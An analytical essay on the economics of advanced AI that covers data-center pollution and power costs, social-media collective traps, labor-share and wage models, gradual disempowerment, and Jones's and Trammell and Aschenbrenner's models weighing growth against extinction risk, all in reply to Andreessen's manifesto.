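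xAI might have spared its neighbors much of this at little cost to itself. A study described in the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026) puts the health damage from 41 permanent turbines at Southaven at $30 million to $44 million a year. The law center represents the NAACP and paid for the study, so its figure may be on the high side. But xAI plans to install about 860,000 Nvidia chips at its Colossus sites. If the 41 turbines powered only half of them, even the higher estimate would come to about $100 a year per chip, and each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. A charge that size wouldn't stop anyone from building a data center, though it might persuade them to buy better pollution controls or put the turbines farther from a school.

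The company has also spent $35 million on an electrical substation and $80 million on a water recycling plant in Memphis, according to Fortune (2025). Both may well benefit the city, but neither reduces air pollution in Southaven.

### Electricity bills

Data centers can also make electricity more expensive for others on the same grid. PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States, holds auctions to pay power plants for being available. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centers added $7.3 billion to the cost of these payments for the year starting in June 2026. That is about $110 per person, though businesses pay part of it.

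More demand for electricity doesn't always raise its price. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found in 2025 that prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more, because utilities could spread the cost of their wires over more sales. Spreading costs this way works while a grid has spare capacity, but PJM has been running short of it.

When a household pays $10 more for the same electricity, the owner of an existing power plant gets $10 more, so the household's loss is matched by an equal gain in money, unlike the harm when smoke makes someone ill. The household may still lose more welfare than the owner gains if it is poorer. A higher bill does reflect an external cost when a utility builds a power line for one data center and charges all its customers for it, because the data center then pays less than its electricity costs to supply.

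### When people use something they wish didn't exist

Pollution mostly harms people who didn't buy the product. Social media can also harm its own users, because each person who joins makes it harder for others to stay away. A student whose friends arrange everything on Instagram may join only to avoid being left out.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this on college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). They asked how much users would have to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else stayed, which is the standard way to measure consumer surplus from a free product. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did much the same for chatbots. Bursztyn and colleagues then asked what it would be worth to have other students deactivate their accounts too. These were the average answers in the 2023 draft:

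| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users need to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| What users would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |
| What non-users would pay for everyone else to leave | $67 | $39 |

These answers are consistent. If a month in which nobody uses TikTok is worth zero to the average user, a month in which everyone uses it is worth −$28. She would need $59 to leave alone, so being off TikTok while everyone else is on it is worth −$28 − $59 = −$87. She stays because losing $28 is better than losing $87. An economist who asked only the first question would record a benefit of $59 a month from a product that makes her $28 worse off.

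The results undermine the assumption in Andreessen's defense of markets that people benefit from the products they choose to use. When other students use the app, each student gains from using it too, so the choice is sensible. But they would all be better off if nobody used it, and no student can bring that about by leaving. The platform's advertising revenue still counts toward GDP.

Students differed widely around these averages. About 64 percent of active TikTok users and 48 percent of active Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed, but many others were glad to have it. College students are also unusually dependent on each other's habits, and a shared month off might seem more attractive than a permanent ban. If TikTok alone disappeared, some of them would probably move to a similar app and be no better off. Bursztyn and colleagues still find, in the version published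 in 2025, that the average benefit turns negative once they count the harm to non-users.

Some of the value that people put on chatbots might be of this kind. A student who gave them up for a month would fall behind classmates who kept them, and would want payment for that even if the whole class would learn more without them. The average user asks for $124.50, but we can't tell how much of that is for falling behind others, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked only about giving up the tools while other people kept them. The share is probably very small for someone who uses a chatbot to understand a lease or a blood test.

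### Whether richer countries clean up

Andreessen responds to worries about pollution by claiming that "a technologically advanced society improves the natural environment". Economists' version of this claim, the environmental Kuznets curve, is that pollution rises as a poor country industrializes and falls once it is rich. People with enough to eat care more about clean air, and a rich country can afford filters and inspectors.

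Sulfur dioxide fits the curve well. American emissions fell from about 31 million tons in 1970 to less than 2 million in the early 2020s, while real GDP roughly quadrupled.

But 1970 was also the year Congress passed the modern Clean Air Act. In 1990, Congress added a national cap on sulfur from power plants and let companies trade emission permits, so a plant saved money on every ton it didn't emit. Deregulated railroads also helped cut emissions by bringing cheap low-sulfur coal from Wyoming, and after about 2008, cheap natural gas replaced much of the coal. Technology and markets therefore deserve part of the credit.

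Air pollution from American factories fell by 60 percent between 1990 and 2008, even as their output grew. The economists Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker concluded in 2018 that stricter regulation explained most of the fall, and that higher productivity and foreign trade explained much less. China is further evidence that policy matters more than income. Its sulfur emissions started falling around 2007, after the government made power plants install scrubbers. At the time, the average Chinese income was about a third of what the average American income had been in 1970. Satellite measurements suggest that the emissions fell by about 75 percent over the next decade.

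The American permit system was also too lenient. Muller and colleagues found that, at most plants, a permit to emit a ton of sulfur dioxide cost less than the damage that ton caused. A cap that matched the permit price to the damage would have prevented about $30 billion of harm a year.

Andreessen points out that Americans emit less carbon dioxide per person than they did a century ago. This is roughly right. They emit about 14 tons each now, and emitted somewhat more in the early 1920s, when they burned a lot of coal. But there are now three times as many Americans, so the country emits about two and a half times as much in total, and warming depends on the total. World emissions from fossil fuels set another record in 2024, at more than 37 billion tons.

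American emissions have fallen by about a fifth since 2005 without a national price on carbon, while the economy has grown by about 40 percent. Accelerationists can fairly credit technology with much of this drop, since gas, wind and solar power replaced coal, though subsidies also helped. But replacing coal with gas cuts sulfur much more than carbon dioxide. Muller and colleagues estimate that ordinary air pollution from gas plants did 34 cents of damage per dollar of value added, and that including carbon dioxide raised the total to $1.30. Sulfur also leaves the air within days or weeks, whereas much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries, so lower carbon emissions only slow the buildup.

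Carbon pricing reduces emissions. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues reviewed evaluations of 21 carbon-pricing schemes in 2024 and found that at least 17 had cut emissions, mostly by 5 to 21 percent. Many of the prices were low, so a price equal to the damage would probably cut emissions more. An accelerationist could support such a price without giving up on markets. Companies could still build whatever they liked as long as they paid for the harm, and the price would reward anyone who invented a cleaner method.

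Growth probably makes such policies easier to pass, because richer voters want cleaner air and can afford it. This worked for sulfur partly because many of the people breathing it could vote in the country that emitted it. Much of the harm from carbon falls on foreigners and people not yet born, who can't vote for limits in the country that emits it, so we can't count on growth to clean up carbon as it helped clean up sulfur. Most of the harm would also fall on these groups if an AI company caused human extinction.

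## Growth that needs fewer people

Foreigners and people not yet born have little influence over the firms and governments that harm them. Workers, customers and taxpayers have had more because firms and governments have needed them. Rudolf and Florence thought people were lucky that industrial power came to depend on a large, prosperous middle class. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how that dependence works and argue that AI could end it.

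Workers have received about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. A carmaker that wants to sell more cars has to hire people, and enough households have to be able to afford a car. Governments have also relied on people as taxpayers, soldiers, clerks and police. A state that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had good reason to pay for schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator had to worry that his police might refuse to fire on a crowd.

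Kulveit and colleagues think this pressure may do more to keep economies and governments serving people than any deliberate action, such as voting or boycotting a company. They admit its importance is hard to see, since nobody has lived without it.

People gain power from their work when they are free to withhold it. Plantation owners in the American South depended on workers but enslaved them, so being needed didn't protect the workers. People can also have power that doesn't come from their work. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, whom employers and armies mostly don't need, partly because pensioners vote.

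### A government that could live on oil

Some governments already get most of their revenue without relying on the work or taxes of most of their people. Political scientists call them rentier states because they live on rents from resources such as oil. Equatorial Guinea, a Central African country of fewer than two million people, became one after companies found large oil fields there in the 1990s. The oil industry employs few people and relies on skilled foreigners, according to Unbound Medicine's *Equatorial Guinea*. The government could therefore collect its share of the revenue whether or not its citizens could read or had clean water.

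By 2014, Equatorial Guinea's national income per head had reached $21,056, the highest in Africa, but the country ranked 138th of 188 on the Human Development Index, according to the campaign group The Borgen Project. The oil price then collapsed. Between 2014 and 2024, GDP per head fell by more than half, and by 2022 about 58 percent of people were living on less than $8.30 a day, according to the World Bank (2025). The World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea* reports that 24 percent of people still have no electricity and 32 percent have no piped water, despite heavy spending on infrastructure.

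Even after that fall, GDP per head was more than twice the African average in 2024. Life expectancy was 63.7 years, 1.7 years below the African average, according to CountryXRay's *Equatorial Guinea*, an unsigned compilation of data. The World Bank's figure is lower, at 60.7 years. OpenFactbook's *Equatorial Guinea* reports 77 infant deaths per 1,000 births and health spending of 3.4 percent of GDP.

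Equatorial Guinea was badly governed long before its oil boom. It lived through a murderous dictatorship in the 1970s, and its president, Teodoro Obiang, seized power in 1979. Oil let him and a small elite grow rich without making the rest of the country productive. Norway was already a democracy with strong unions and an honest tax office when it found oil in 1969, and its people got most of the benefit. Its government also still needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, because oil didn't replace them in the way AI might.

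### Nearly seven times the output and less pay

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output, of which workers get 60 and the owners of everything else get 40. Output then grows by 10 percent a year for 20 years. Over the same period, AI takes over most jobs, and the labor share (the fraction of national income paid to workers) falls from 60 percent to 6 percent.

| | At the start | After 20 years |
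|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 673 |
| Labor share | 60% | 6% |
| Income from labor | 60 | 40 |
| Other income | 40 | 632 |

Output is 6.7 times as large, but workers as a group earn a third less. Their total pay falls below its starting point only once the labor share drops below about 9 percent, so growth this fast can hide a large decline in their share.

The logarithmic relation between income and welfare allows a rough estimate of the effect on the whole population. Suppose 90 percent of people live entirely on wages, the other 10 percent are owners who live entirely on other income, and the population stays the same. The owners' incomes rise almost sixteenfold, yet average welfare falls slightly, because each wage earner loses less welfare than each owner gains but there are nine times as many wage earners. If more than about one person in eight were an owner, average welfare would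 rise.

A tax of only about 3 percent on other income would bring workers back to 60 units, but restoring their share to 60 percent of output would require a tax of about 57 percent. In this example, a society could easily prevent poverty and still become far less equal.

### Two models of wages

The labor share in that example is an assumption, but economists have tried to work out what would happen to it. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) break all human work into small tasks of differing complexity. As technology improves, machines can do increasingly complex tasks. This takes work away from people, but it also makes the economy richer, which raises demand for the tasks only people can still do.

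A simple model of this kind shows how the two effects compete. Suppose the economy needs every task, one task can't easily replace another, and machines do all the tasks they can. The wage is then

w = (h·Y/L)^(1/s)

where h is the share of tasks that only people can do, Y is output, L is the number of workers, and s, which is less than 1, measures how easily one task can stand in for another. If output doubles while h halves, the wage stays the same. In the twenty-year example, wages would hold up as long as people kept at least 15 percent of the tasks they do now.

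Korinek and Suh find that wages may rise forever if automation goes slowly enough, because there is always enough work left for people. This requires increasingly complex tasks that people can do and machines can't yet. If the complexity of the tasks people can do has a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation spreads faster than investors can build the machines, leaving too many workers competing for the remaining tasks. A fixed supply of inputs such as land can deepen the fall.

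Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, notes that the only wage chart in *Gradual Disempowerment* follows the scenario with a limit. That scenario seems more likely in the very long run, since human brains are finite, but that argument doesn't establish whether machines will reach the limit in ten years or two hundred. In *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*, a set of JVI lecture slides from 2024, Korinek says labor "loses the race" if AI can do everything a brain does, and proposes using some of the extra output to compensate workers.

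In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) starts from assumptions that look harsher but reaches a gentler result. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work, including physical work, using a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute will grow without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as live performance and crafts. Growth requires bottleneck work to expand, but it can continue without more supplementary work. Machines therefore end up doing at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

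In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = A·(Q + H)

A worker's wage equals the output of the compute needed to replace her at the hardest task she can do. That amount stops growing while the economy's total compute, Q, keeps growing, so her wage no longer rises with the economy. The labor share is H/(Q + H), where H is the compute needed to replace all workers in this way, and it shrinks toward zero. Supplementary work doesn't change this, because employers would automate it if wages exceeded the cost of the compute.

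How soon this would happen depends on very uncertain numbers. Restrepo puts the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If replacing each of 3.5 billion workers took 10¹⁶ operations a second, the world would need more than 500,000 times its present compute before the labor share fell to 6 percent. That would take 19 years if compute doubled every year, or 26 years if replacing each worker took 10¹⁸.

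Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and be better off. On his assumptions, the twenty-year example is impossible, because with output at 6.7 times its old level, the labor share would still be at least 9 percent.

Restrepo's conclusion differs from Korinek and Suh's partly because labor is the only input in his economy before AI arrives. Real workers use trucks, offices, land and electricity, and people who left to start a zone without AI would have to compete with the owners of AI to buy them. Restrepo says the proof fails if output depends on other finite resources, though he expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy. Even in his model, the total can hide large individual losses, because a person's pay drops at once when a new algorithm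 suddenly automates the last scarce task in their line of work.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Andreessen writes that comparative advantage, in a properly free market, "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". Comparative advantage is an idea from the economist David Ricardo, who showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

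Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, while Ana can write one report or cook one meal. The machine's owner gives up five reports for every meal it cooks, and Ana gives up only one. If Ana cooks and sells her meals for three reports each, she and the owner both gain, even though the machine is better at both jobs.

If there are enough machines for some to cook too, a meal will sell for five reports, because the machines' owners give up five reports to produce a meal. Ana now earns the equivalent of five reports an hour, far more than she could write herself in that time. But an hour's work still buys her one meal, the same as if she cooked for herself. So far, both Andreessen and Restrepo are right.

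Now suppose kitchens are scarce, and the price of a meal rises to six reports. In an hour, a machine can cook meals worth 120 reports instead of writing 100, so its owner can pay up to 20 reports to rent a kitchen for that hour. Ana could pay at most five. The machine owners rent the kitchens, and Ana goes back to writing one report an hour, which buys a sixth of a meal. She still has a comparative advantage in cooking, but she can't use it, and she no longer earns enough to feed herself.

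Comparative advantage guarantees people useful employment only if they can get the land, energy and equipment their work requires, the work pays enough to live on, and hiring them is worth an employer's trouble. If checking an hour of someone's work costs more than the work is worth, nobody will hire them at any wage. Americans kept about 26 million horses and mules in 1915, but only about 3 million by 1960. The animals could still pull carts, but most were no longer worth their feed. Unlike horses, people can own property and vote, but these protections don't come from comparative advantage.

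Andreessen also argues that technology drives wages up because it raises productivity, and wages depend on the worker's marginal productivity. But marginal productivity is what one more worker would add, and technology can leave that unchanged while greatly raising output per worker. Suppose a warehouse has ten workers, and the owner replaces nine of them with 99 robots that cost $20 a day each to run. If every worker and robot packs 100 boxes a day, output per worker rises a hundredfold. But one more worker would still add only 100 boxes a day, and the owner won't pay her more than $20 for them because a robot can pack them for that much.

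Andreessen says that 300 years of history prove his point, and the long-run record mostly supports him, despite some bad stretches. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that in one of these, from 1780 to 1840, British output per worker rose by 46 percent while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Wages caught up later because new machines still needed people to run them and made each of those people more valuable. Technology stops raising wages when another machine can do the work as well as another worker and costs less.

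### Who would own the machines

If most income comes from machines, people's welfare depends heavily on how many people own the machines. The economist Thomas Piketty claimed that inequality tends to grow until wars or taxes interrupt it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that he was wrong about the past. In their view, when the rich accumulated hammers, hammers became less valuable and the workers needed to use them became more valuable, so returns fell and wages rose. That correction stops once robots can use the hammers instead of workers.

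The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for publicly traded stock. If all income came from capital, incomes would be at least about as unequal as wealth is now, and probably more so, since many families own little besides a house, which would contribute nothing to an automated economy. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import equipment that makes underused workers more productive.

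Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that the labor share can reach zero only in extreme cases. In one, machines can replace people perfectly in every job. In the other, capital grows forever without its returns falling below what savers want, perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year after wear and obsolescence. Rapid progress in AI makes chips obsolete sooner, which raises the return investors need before those losses. He thinks capital's share could well rise to 60 or 70 percent and then stop. He adds that taxing capital would hurt workers while they still matter to production, because they would have less equipment to work with.

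Albrecht argues persuasively that the labor share won't fall to zero, but workers can be better off even if it falls a long way. In the twenty-year example, a labor share of 30 percent would leave them earning 3.4 times as much as at the start. They lose only if it falls below 9 percent, which is not as low as his extreme case but far below the range he finds plausible. The hosts of the economics podcast empiricrafting also expect people to keep some share of income for centuries. After reading Restrepo, one of them gave a 71 percent chance, up from 70, that real wages would be higher a century after AI can do all work than they are today.

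### Whether governments would still answer to people

People could have more money than ever and still lose their influence. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and think governments are likely to contribute to it. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies gains less by educating its citizens. A government with AI police and soldiers doesn't have to worry that they will refuse an order, and may be able to break up a protest before it starts. Elections could continue while officials take most of their advice, and even the wording of laws, from AI systems.

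Using one institution to repair another could make things worse. If governments taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would no longer be poor, but they would rely on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Companies could also use their growing wealth to lobby against the taxes. All of this could happen even if AI systems did what they were told. Each firm hands decisions to AI because its rivals do, and each country does the same because it fears the others.

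Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts, since governments would no longer need to reward hard work by letting people keep most of what they earn. They also doubt that people need to be useful to have power. People who can do great damage also have to be listened to, and technology may give many people that ability. They hope for a milder version, in which people have enough power to demand a say but not enough to bring down the world, though they don't describe how it would work. They compare the loss of economic power to the loss of physical work, after which people had to go to the gym to stay fit, though they acknowledge that obesity rose.

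Another criticism is that such stories leave too little room for interruptions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that AI keeps progressing while people steadily lose influence. But people who lose their jobs keep their votes for some time, and could use those votes to tax AI companies, limit automation or keep human officials in charge. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a country which did this alone might fall behind its rivals. That danger is real, but it is a reason to expect a hard political fight, and nobody can predict the winner from incentives alone. Oil gave the rulers of Norway and Equatorial Guinea similar incentives, and the results were very different.

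### Machines that buy from machines

As the extreme outcome of this process, Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy where nearly all activity serves AI operations, such as building computers to run calculations that no person understands or wants. GDP could keep growing in such an economy.

National accountants treat everything a company buys as either an ingredient of its product or an investment, never as consumption. Ingredients don't add to GDP separately, so two AI companies can't raise GDP just by selling each other computing time that they use up. But if the companies build robots, power plants and data centers, these count as investment, which is part of GDP even if the machines only ever make more machines.

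Suppose again that GDP starts at 100, and leave out government and foreign trade. People consume 70 and firms invest 30. If consumption stays at 70 while GDP grows by 10 percent a year for 20 years, GDP reaches 673 and investment rises to 603, about 20 times its starting level, but people eat no better and live in no better houses. If their consumption then fell by half, GDP would drop by about 5 percent, which is less than the economy gains in a year.

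The Soviet Union went some way in this direction in the early 1930s, when its factories, dams and steel output grew rapidly while millions of people starved. A planner forced that choice on the country. In a market economy, people normally build machines because somebody will eventually buy what the machines make, and shareholders want dividends they can spend. An economy without human consumers would need owners who always prefer more machines to consumption. Those owners might be people, since Trammell and Patel argue that those who save the most and invest for long-run growth will eventually own nearly everything. They might also be AI systems, if the law let AI systems own property or if companies became so automated that their shareholders no longer controlled them.

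People might be no poorer in absolute terms, but Kulveit and colleagues would still count the result as an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct the world's resources to anything they wanted. The loss would be much worse if the machines' owners also outbid people for land and energy, as they outbid Ana for a kitchen.

### Jobs in 2026

So far, AI has not put large numbers of people out of work. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. They reported in 2025 that chatbots had made almost no difference to either, even in occupations such as programming and customer support. Yale University's Budget Lab found in October 2025 that the mix of American jobs was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet spread.

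Young workers may be an exception. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen updated their research on American employment in a paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. They report that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. This is consistent with no widespread displacement because the group is small. If 7 percent of workers are that age and a fifth of them have such jobs, the gap amounts to less than 0.3 percent of all employment.

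AI is one plausible reason for the gap, since beginners often do the routine work that AI does well. Higher interest rates and a slump in hiring after the pandemic also hurt young programmers, and these causes are hard to separate. If AI is responsible, firms may be saving money now by not training workers they will need later, or they may be betting that they won't need those workers.

These studies count against predictions that AI would already have caused mass unemployment, but they don't favor either of Korinek and Suh's scenarios over the other. In the chart that Kulveit and colleagues adapted from that model, wages rise at first even on the path to full automation, because machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. The labor market should therefore look healthy early on in both scenarios.

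Software may show sooner which path the economy is on, because AI already writes so much of the code. Demirer and colleagues found that human work still limits how many finished programs are released. If that remains true, programmers who review code and decide what to release should become scarcer and better paid as the amount of code grows. If agents learn to do that work too, software companies' revenue could keep rising while the total they pay programmers falls.

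## Growth and the risk of catastrophe

Job losses eventually show up in wage or employment figures, but a tail risk (a small chance of a very large loss) can leave no trace in economic statistics for decades. An insurer that covers earthquakes and keeps no reserves will report a profit every year until an earthquake happens, and its accounts will look better than those of a rival that sets money aside.

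National accounts have the same defect. Nobody subtracts anything from GDP for a disaster that people avoided by luck. If an AI company moves a hundred engineers from making its systems more capable to making them safer, growth may slow slightly, and the lower risk won't appear anywhere in the accounts.

### A gamble that looks like growth

Suppose advanced AI makes output grow by 10 percent a year but also brings a 1 percent chance each year that everyone dies. If people survive for 40 years, output will be about 45 times larger. But the chance that everyone dies within those 40 years is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent.

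Statisticians in the surviving cases would have recorded 40 years of 10 percent growth, the same as if there had been no danger. They would also have learned little about the danger from surviving. Someone who initially thought the yearly risk was equally likely to be 1 percent or zero should still think, after 40 safe years, that there is a 40 percent chance it was 1 percent.

If output after extinction counts as zero, the gamble's expected output after 40 years is about 30 times today's. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would raise output to only 2.2 times today's level, so a planner who maximizes expected output should take the gamble. She should take it at any yearly risk below 7.3 percent, although at that level the chance of extinction within 40 years is 95 percent. Output is so large in the few cases without extinction that it offsets all the others in the average, much as a few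 enormous errors can account for the top scores on a thick-tailed measure.

Most people would refuse a 95 percent chance of death for the sake of a higher average. Whether they should accept a one-in-three chance of death depends on how much being 45 times richer would improve their lives.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who devised the consumption-based welfare measure with Klenow, tried to work this out. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses a standard formula for how well off a person is at a level of consumption c:

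u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c if γ = 1

Today's average consumption equals 1, and being dead has a welfare of zero. The constant ū sets how much better it is to be alive than dead. The parameter γ (gamma) measures risk aversion, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, welfare is logarithmic in consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

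To set ū, Jones starts from a common American estimate that the remaining life of a 40-year-old is worth about $10 million. Spread over 40 years, this comes to $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption. He then asks how long society should run an AI that raises consumption by a fraction g each year and kills everyone with probability δ. One more year is worth the risk as long as

u(c)/(u′(c)·c) < g/δ

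The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money benefits them less. With growth of 10 percent and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the right side is 10, so society should stop when the value of a year of life reaches 10.

| γ | Value of a year of life | Years of AI growth | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk accepted |
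|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8√c − 2 | 8.1 | 2.25 | 8% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The second row uses Jones's formula with a value of γ that he leaves out. Consumption grows 55-fold rather than 45-fold in the first row because Jones compounds growth continuously.

With γ at 2, the formula for welfare becomes 7 − 1/c. Welfare is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Since a person would lose 6 by dying and gain only 1 from unlimited wealth, no amount of consumption could justify more than a one-in-seven chance of death.

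The answer is just as sensitive to the size of the risk. If the AI is twice as dangerous, with a 2 percent chance of extinction each year, the right side falls to 5 and society shouldn't run it at all for any γ in the table. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the point.

Over the range of incomes people have had, surveys support a roughly logarithmic relation between income and life satisfaction. An accelerationist could fairly cite this relation, which is the case most favorable to the gamble. Jones notes that Americans already consume about 50 times as much as people in the poorest countries, so the relation would have to hold across another gap of about that size. If it held at every level of income, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for unlimited consumption, a result Jones finds unappealing. Economists who estimate γ from people's choices about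 saving and work usually get a value above 1.

The calculation also assumes that consumption would never grow without AI. Under logarithmic utility, taking the gamble for 40 years gives a two-thirds chance of a welfare level of 10, or an expected value of 6.7. Ordinary growth of 2 percent would raise welfare to 6.8 over the same period at no risk. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's paper and similarly found that allowing for growth without AI weakens the case for accepting high risks.

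### If AI also lengthens lives

Jones's second model does include ordinary growth. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which makes life expectancy 100 years. Adopting AI brings a one-time risk of extinction on the first day and faster growth forever after. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the largest one-time risk worth accepting.

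| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For a cautious society, halving the death rate matters far more than infinite wealth. Extra consumption soon loses its value, but a year of life gained is worth about as much as a year lost to extinction. In this model, halving the death rate would justify a 25 percent risk of extinction even if nobody got any richer.

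This favors medicine more than growth. If safer tools such as AlphaFold and its successors could provide most of the gain in lifespan, that gain would no longer count in favor of the dangerous AI. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people. Each person faces the same risk in both cases, but only extinction prevents all later generations from living. He acknowledges that many people would therefore accept less risk than his tables allow.

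His first paper leaves out the option of paying to make AI safer, but *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers it. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. If the risk is spread over two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how much it reduces the risk. Safety research that removed only a fifth of the risk would be worth a fifth as much. In most of the cases he tried, spending at least 1 percent of GDP made sense even if he gave no weight to future generations.

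For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Shulman and Thornley also conclude, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes according to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Following this advice might slow a country's economic growth and still leave its citizens better off.

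### Whether faster growth could be safer

Jones assumes that people are safe if growth stops. Trammell and Aschenbrenner dispute this in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), and their model is accelerationists' best argument about catastrophe.

Some dangers persist for as long as a society stays at a given level of technology, as the danger of nuclear war does. Suppose the world has to pass through a stage where the risk of catastrophe is 0.5 percent a year. If the stage lasts 100 years, the chance of catastrophe is about 39 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance falls to about 22 percent. Stopping partway would be worst, because even a small yearly risk that never ends makes catastrophe practically certain.

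Speed helps here only if the later stages are safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think they could be, because rich societies can afford more safety. In their model,

consumption = A·x and yearly risk = δ̄·A^α·x^β

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people keep after paying for safety, and the other letters are positive constants. Better technology raises the risk, but a smaller x lowers it. Because β is larger than α, a society that spent all its growth on safety and kept consumption fixed would grow steadily safer. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a sensible government lowers x. The yearly risk first rises and then falls, like pollution on the environmental Kuznets curve.

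The risk falls fast enough to give people a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1. With logarithmic utility, people remain so eager for more consumption that catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. An accelerationist therefore can't use both arguments at once, because Jones's one-in-three gamble is worthwhile under logarithmic utility, but the higher values of γ that allow long-run survival in this model make Jones's planner cautious.

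The benefit of speed may also be small. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example, γ is 1.5, today's risk is 0.1 percent a year, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

Advanced AI may pose a different kind of danger, one that comes from developing a technology rather than living with it. Doubling the speed of development halves the dangerous period, so the total risk stays the same if the risk per year doubles. But if the risk per year quadruples, perhaps because researchers have no time to learn from one system before they build the next, the total risk doubles. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, good policy often offsets this increase, partly because they assume that one safety measure can cover several experiments at once. That assumption fits monitoring sewage for new viruses,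 but it mostly doesn't fit checking each new AI system for hidden dangers.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner wrote in the abstract of a 2025 version of their paper that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". That claim is about technology advancing on all fronts, but effective accelerationists want to speed up AI above all. The 2024 version includes an example in which dangerous technology speeds up while protective measures don't, and catastrophe becomes certain.

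The argument depends most heavily on regulation, because growth lowers risk in the model largely by leading governments to regulate severely sooner. Without that regulation, there would be much less reason to expect growth to be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Andreessen's manifesto as a possible example of the view that society should never give up much consumption for safety, and say their paper does not support that view.

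Governments might also fail to buy safety even when they can afford it. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly one dollar in every 850,000 of its output. This figure is probably far too low, since it omits regulation and work with other aims, but even a hundredfold correction would leave a tiny share. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises the same concern about AI, along with the possibility that AI systems' values become fixed before society is rich enough to act.

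### The deaths that delay would cause

Andreessen argues more simply for speed, writing in his manifesto that slowing AI "will cost lives" and calling deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Delay does harm people if AI would cure diseases sooner, and Jones's results on mortality suggest the harm could be large.

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI prevented all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, which is an extreme assumption, a year's delay would result in the deaths of about 0.75 percent of the world's population. The delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Andreessen could still be right that delay is a mistake, but he would need to show that a year's delay lowers the chance of extinction by less than that.

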